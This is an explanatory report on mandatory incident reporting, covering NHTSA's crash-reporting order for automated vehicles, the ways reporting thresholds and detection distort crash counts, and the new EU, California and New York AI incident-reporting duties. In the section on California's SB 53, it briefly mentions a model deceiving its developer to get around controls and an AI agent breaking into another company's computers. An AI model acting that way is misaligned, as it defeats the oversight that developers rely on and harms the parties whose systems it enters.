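Regulators seldom see AI failures as directly as Arena sees private trials, so they order companies to report them. This might remove the selection effect, since companies can no longer choose to stay silent. The United States provides a good test because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021.

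### Who has to report a crash

The duty applies only to companies that NHTSA names, currently 106 according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Car owners and independent dealers are exempt. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A crash on a public road counts if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these thresholds:

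| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or no other vehicle was involved | Monthly report | No report |
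| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The duty to report a crash begins when a company has notice of it. A complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper article counts as notice, even if the company has not verified it. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Companies do not always report fully, even when reporting is compulsory. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise in 2024 because the company had failed to report the crash fully.

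### What the 2025 amendment did to the counts

Until 16 June 2025, companies had to report automated-driving crashes with any property damage. The amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold and removed most duplicate reports. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records for July 2021 to December 2024 and found 977 separate incidents, so counting records would have overstated the number of incidents by 73%.

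Waymo (2025), the largest American robotaxi operator, expected the new thresholds to reduce the number of reports. Nobody seems to have published a clean before-and-after comparison, but three sources allow a rough one. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counts 455 crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts their mileage at about 50 million, or 9.1 crashes per million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) counts 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles from June 2025 to April 2026, or 5.6 per million.

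That is a fall of 39%. The new thresholds could explain much of it, but Waymo's driving may also have improved, and the two studies filtered the reports differently. Total crashes in Jang's data still rose, from 828 for the whole industry up to the end of 2024 to 1,622 in the following 20 months, presumably because the fleets grew.

The amendment also changed which small crashes enter the record. Suppose robotaxis have 100 minor collisions with other vehicles, and the other vehicle hits the robotaxi in 80 of them. Under the old rule, the companies report all 100, and the robotaxi is the striking vehicle in 20%. Under the new rule, they report only the 20 in which the robotaxi hit the other vehicle, so the robotaxi is the striking vehicle in every reported collision. Waymo calls the requirement "asymmetric" and has stopped comparing its property-damage crashes with those of human drivers,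 because no human data follow the same rule. The rule is reasonable for NHTSA, which is looking for defects, because a collision from behind usually reveals little about the software of the car in front.

Tow-aways can also make crashes look more severe than they were. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. The automated vehicle was usually stationary, so damage cannot explain the difference. Operators tow a vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. If any tow counts as a sign of severity, reversing crashes make up 10.3 times as large a share of severe crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers, but if only tows of the other vehicle count, none of the reversing crashes are severe.

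In a less noticed change, companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. A missing report could now mean that nothing happened, that the company did not know about an incident, or that it broke the rules.

### Crashes the maker never hears about

A company can report only what it knows. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that carmakers differ widely in how much data their vehicles record and transmit. Robotaxi operators usually learn of a crash at once. Most cars with driver assistance are privately owned, and some makers hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that the system was on. Companies must update a report when they receive new information, but they have no duty to seek it.

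Two hypothetical carmakers each have a driver-assistance system involved in 500 crashes in which airbags deploy. The first receives an automatic signal from 95% of the crashes and reports 475. The second relies on complaints, learns of 10% and reports 50. Both have obeyed the law, but the first looks more than nine times as dangerous because its monitoring is better.

NHTSA expects about 3,704 initial reports a year on driver assistance, which millions of cars have, and 2,810 five-day reports on automated driving, which far fewer have. The tow-away rule accounts for some of the difference in reporting, but companies that run automated vehicles also monitor their fleets, while companies that sell cars with driver assistance often do not.

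### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Human drivers, too, must tell the police in most states about a crash that injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, partly because drivers want to avoid higher insurance premiums.

Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. The table shows how much this matters by combining their figures with Jang's count. Its rates are in crashes per million miles and exclude motorways.

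| Crashes included | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers | Waymo compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All company reports, and all police reports | 9.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 times as many |
| The same, with human crashes doubled to allow for unreported ones | 9.1 | 8.1 | 12% more |
| Only crashes that a reasonable person would report | 1.3 | 4.1 | 68% fewer |

Doubling the human figure assumes that the crashes people don't report resemble the minor ones that companies had to report. That is doubtful, because companies also reported incidents such as a scraped undercarriage. The last row relies on human judgement but has some support. Jang had a language model apply a written version of the same test to a comparable set of crashes and got 26.8%. If Waymo's rate were higher in the same proportion, it would still be about 61% below the human rate.

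Researchers can also compare only severe crashes, which people rarely hide, though this leaves few cases. Injuries are a poor measure of severity here because about half of the driverless vehicles in crashes were empty. In Jang's data, 28% of the more severe driverless crashes injured somebody, compared with 66% of human-driven ones. The figure was 44% for occupied driverless vehicles, so empty vehicles account for about 42% of the gap.

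NHTSA does not require companies to report mileage, and Waymo is the only robotaxi company that publishes enough of it, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for the others even if every crash is in the record. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general problem with data collected for regulators. The data can alert an agency to a failure but is not a sound basis for ranking companies, because they differ in how much and where they operate and in what they can detect.

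Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. This result applies to the industry as a whole, but it cannot show whether any company's vehicles crash more often than people do.

### When reporting is nearly complete

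A legal duty to report is neither necessary nor sufficient for a nearly complete record. In Wei and Heim's example, an estimated 91% of wildlife strikes reach the aviation regulator even though reporting is mostly voluntary. Drivers are legally required to report injury crashes but report about two thirds of them.

Most reports in the wildlife record arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. A pilot who doesn't report a bird strike therefore affects the record less than a driver who doesn't report a dented door that perhaps only one other person saw.

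### The new AI laws

In July 2025, Wei and Heim found incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI only in China and the European Union. China required providers to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to complain. California and New York have since passed their own laws. The table lists the European and American duties.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | What the public will see |
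|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay | No duty to publish the reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law | National authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for the gravest cases | No duty to publish the reports |
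| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Anonymised yearly figures |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Safety incidents | The state, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred | An annual report from a new oversight office |

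Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Until these duties apply, Article 73 will add little to the record. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act will follow in January 2027.

California sets a high threshold for reporting. Its critical safety incidents are harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Most entries in the AIID, such as deepfake scams and false citations, would not qualify. An agent breaking into another company's computers without hurting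 anyone might not qualify either. The law also excludes models developed with less than a set amount of computing power, even if they are dangerous.

California must produce a yearly report of aggregated, anonymised information starting in January 2027, so no figures exist yet. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Each yearly report will cover the incidents the state has reviewed since the previous one, so a year in which it reviews few incidents could look safer than it was. Without company names or a measure of how much the systems are used, readers will not be able to compare developers or calculate an incident rate.

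Congress has not passed an equivalent law. The main frontier-AI bills before it in early December 2026 would create a federal regulator, but developers do not yet have to report anything under them.

### Choosing what a system is for

Wei and Heim describe seven choices that shape a reporting system: its goal, who reports to whom, what type of incident it covers, how close to actual harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

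A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. A system meant to hold companies accountable needs names, penalties and a regulator. One meant to help engineers learn needs people to admit mistakes, and people are less likely to do that if they may be fined. Wei and Heim conclude that a single system rarely does both well. American aviation uses separate systems. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs a confidential one that has received more than two million reports since 1975. With certain exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use these reports to punish anyone.

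NASA's incident-reporting scheme for aviation is hard to copy. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers may also stay out, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details.

CSET's *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"* recommends combining compulsory, voluntary and citizen reports, because each leaves gaps alone. Compulsory reports can cover the most serious events that companies know about. Voluntary reports can cover near misses, which are far more common than harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody. Citizens can report harms that companies have not noticed or do not want to disclose.

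If the citizens' channel were just a public form on a regulator's website, it would miss most people who complain unless companies had to pass complaints on. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency.

Separate channels would also give researchers the independent lists that capture-recapture needs, provided that each report keeps a label showing where it came from.

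### Too many reports, and too little in them

A low threshold produces many reports of minor crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that 78% of the crashes in their final sample were too minor for a reasonable person to report, and they call their method of reading every description unsustainable as fleets grow. The cost to companies is modest, though. NHTSA estimates that each report takes about two hours and that labour costs $2.4 million a year across all companies. Better coding of damage and crash type would let researchers sort the reports without reading them, whereas a higher threshold would mean some were never filed.

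Vague reporting thresholds do more damage. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers denied that problems were related to safety when NHTSA's demands for documents about defects were unclear. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies then didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

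Companies also choose how to describe each crash. Jang had a language model read the descriptions that operators write, and compared the results with the fixed fields on the same forms. For 17.9% of crashes with an airbag deployment, the description didn't mention the airbag and the model classified the crash as too minor to report. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other one, but the model identified this in only seven. Some of those misses may be the model's mistakes. Still, fixed fields are the safer source, and the AI laws will be more useful if regulators ask for specific facts as well as a narrative.

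A company may also find fewer incidents because it searches less. All four AI duties depend in some way on what a developer has discovered or determined, so a developer that never searches its logs has little to report. Anthropic's late discovery of its fourth unauthorised-access incident suggests this problem. Wei and Heim note that firms worried about lawsuits sometimes deliberately keep fewer records. A duty to report therefore works better alongside a duty to keep records, such as the activity logs that Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain. NHTSA's broad definition of notice also helps, because a company cannot ignore a crash that a newspaper has already reported.

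Confidentiality is the hardest objection to dismiss, since a detailed account of a security flaw can help attackers. But companies can claim it too freely. NHTSA lets them request confidentiality for three fields, including the crash description. Teoh and colleagues found redactions in nearly all the descriptions, and some companies had redacted the whole text. NHTSA could still see what had been redacted. Under SB 53, the public will not see the individual reports.

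### From the company's choice to the lawmaker's

Of the six filters between an event and a database, a reporting duty mainly affects disclosure and capture. It does little for detection, attribution or record keeping, and lawmakers now set the scope. If each filter passes 60% of the events that reach it, the record contains 4.7% of all events. If a law raises disclosure and capture to 95% each and changes nothing else, the share rises to 11.7%, and the count grows 2.5-fold with no change in harm. If the law's threshold also cuts the pass rate for scope from 60% to 20%, the share is 3.9%, lower than before the law.

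The smaller record could still be better for some purposes. Companies would find it much harder to hide serious failures they knew about, and readers would know the rule that excluded other cases. Teoh and colleagues could compare robotaxis with human drivers because they could apply the same threshold to both, which nobody can do when inclusion depends on what a journalist considers newsworthy.
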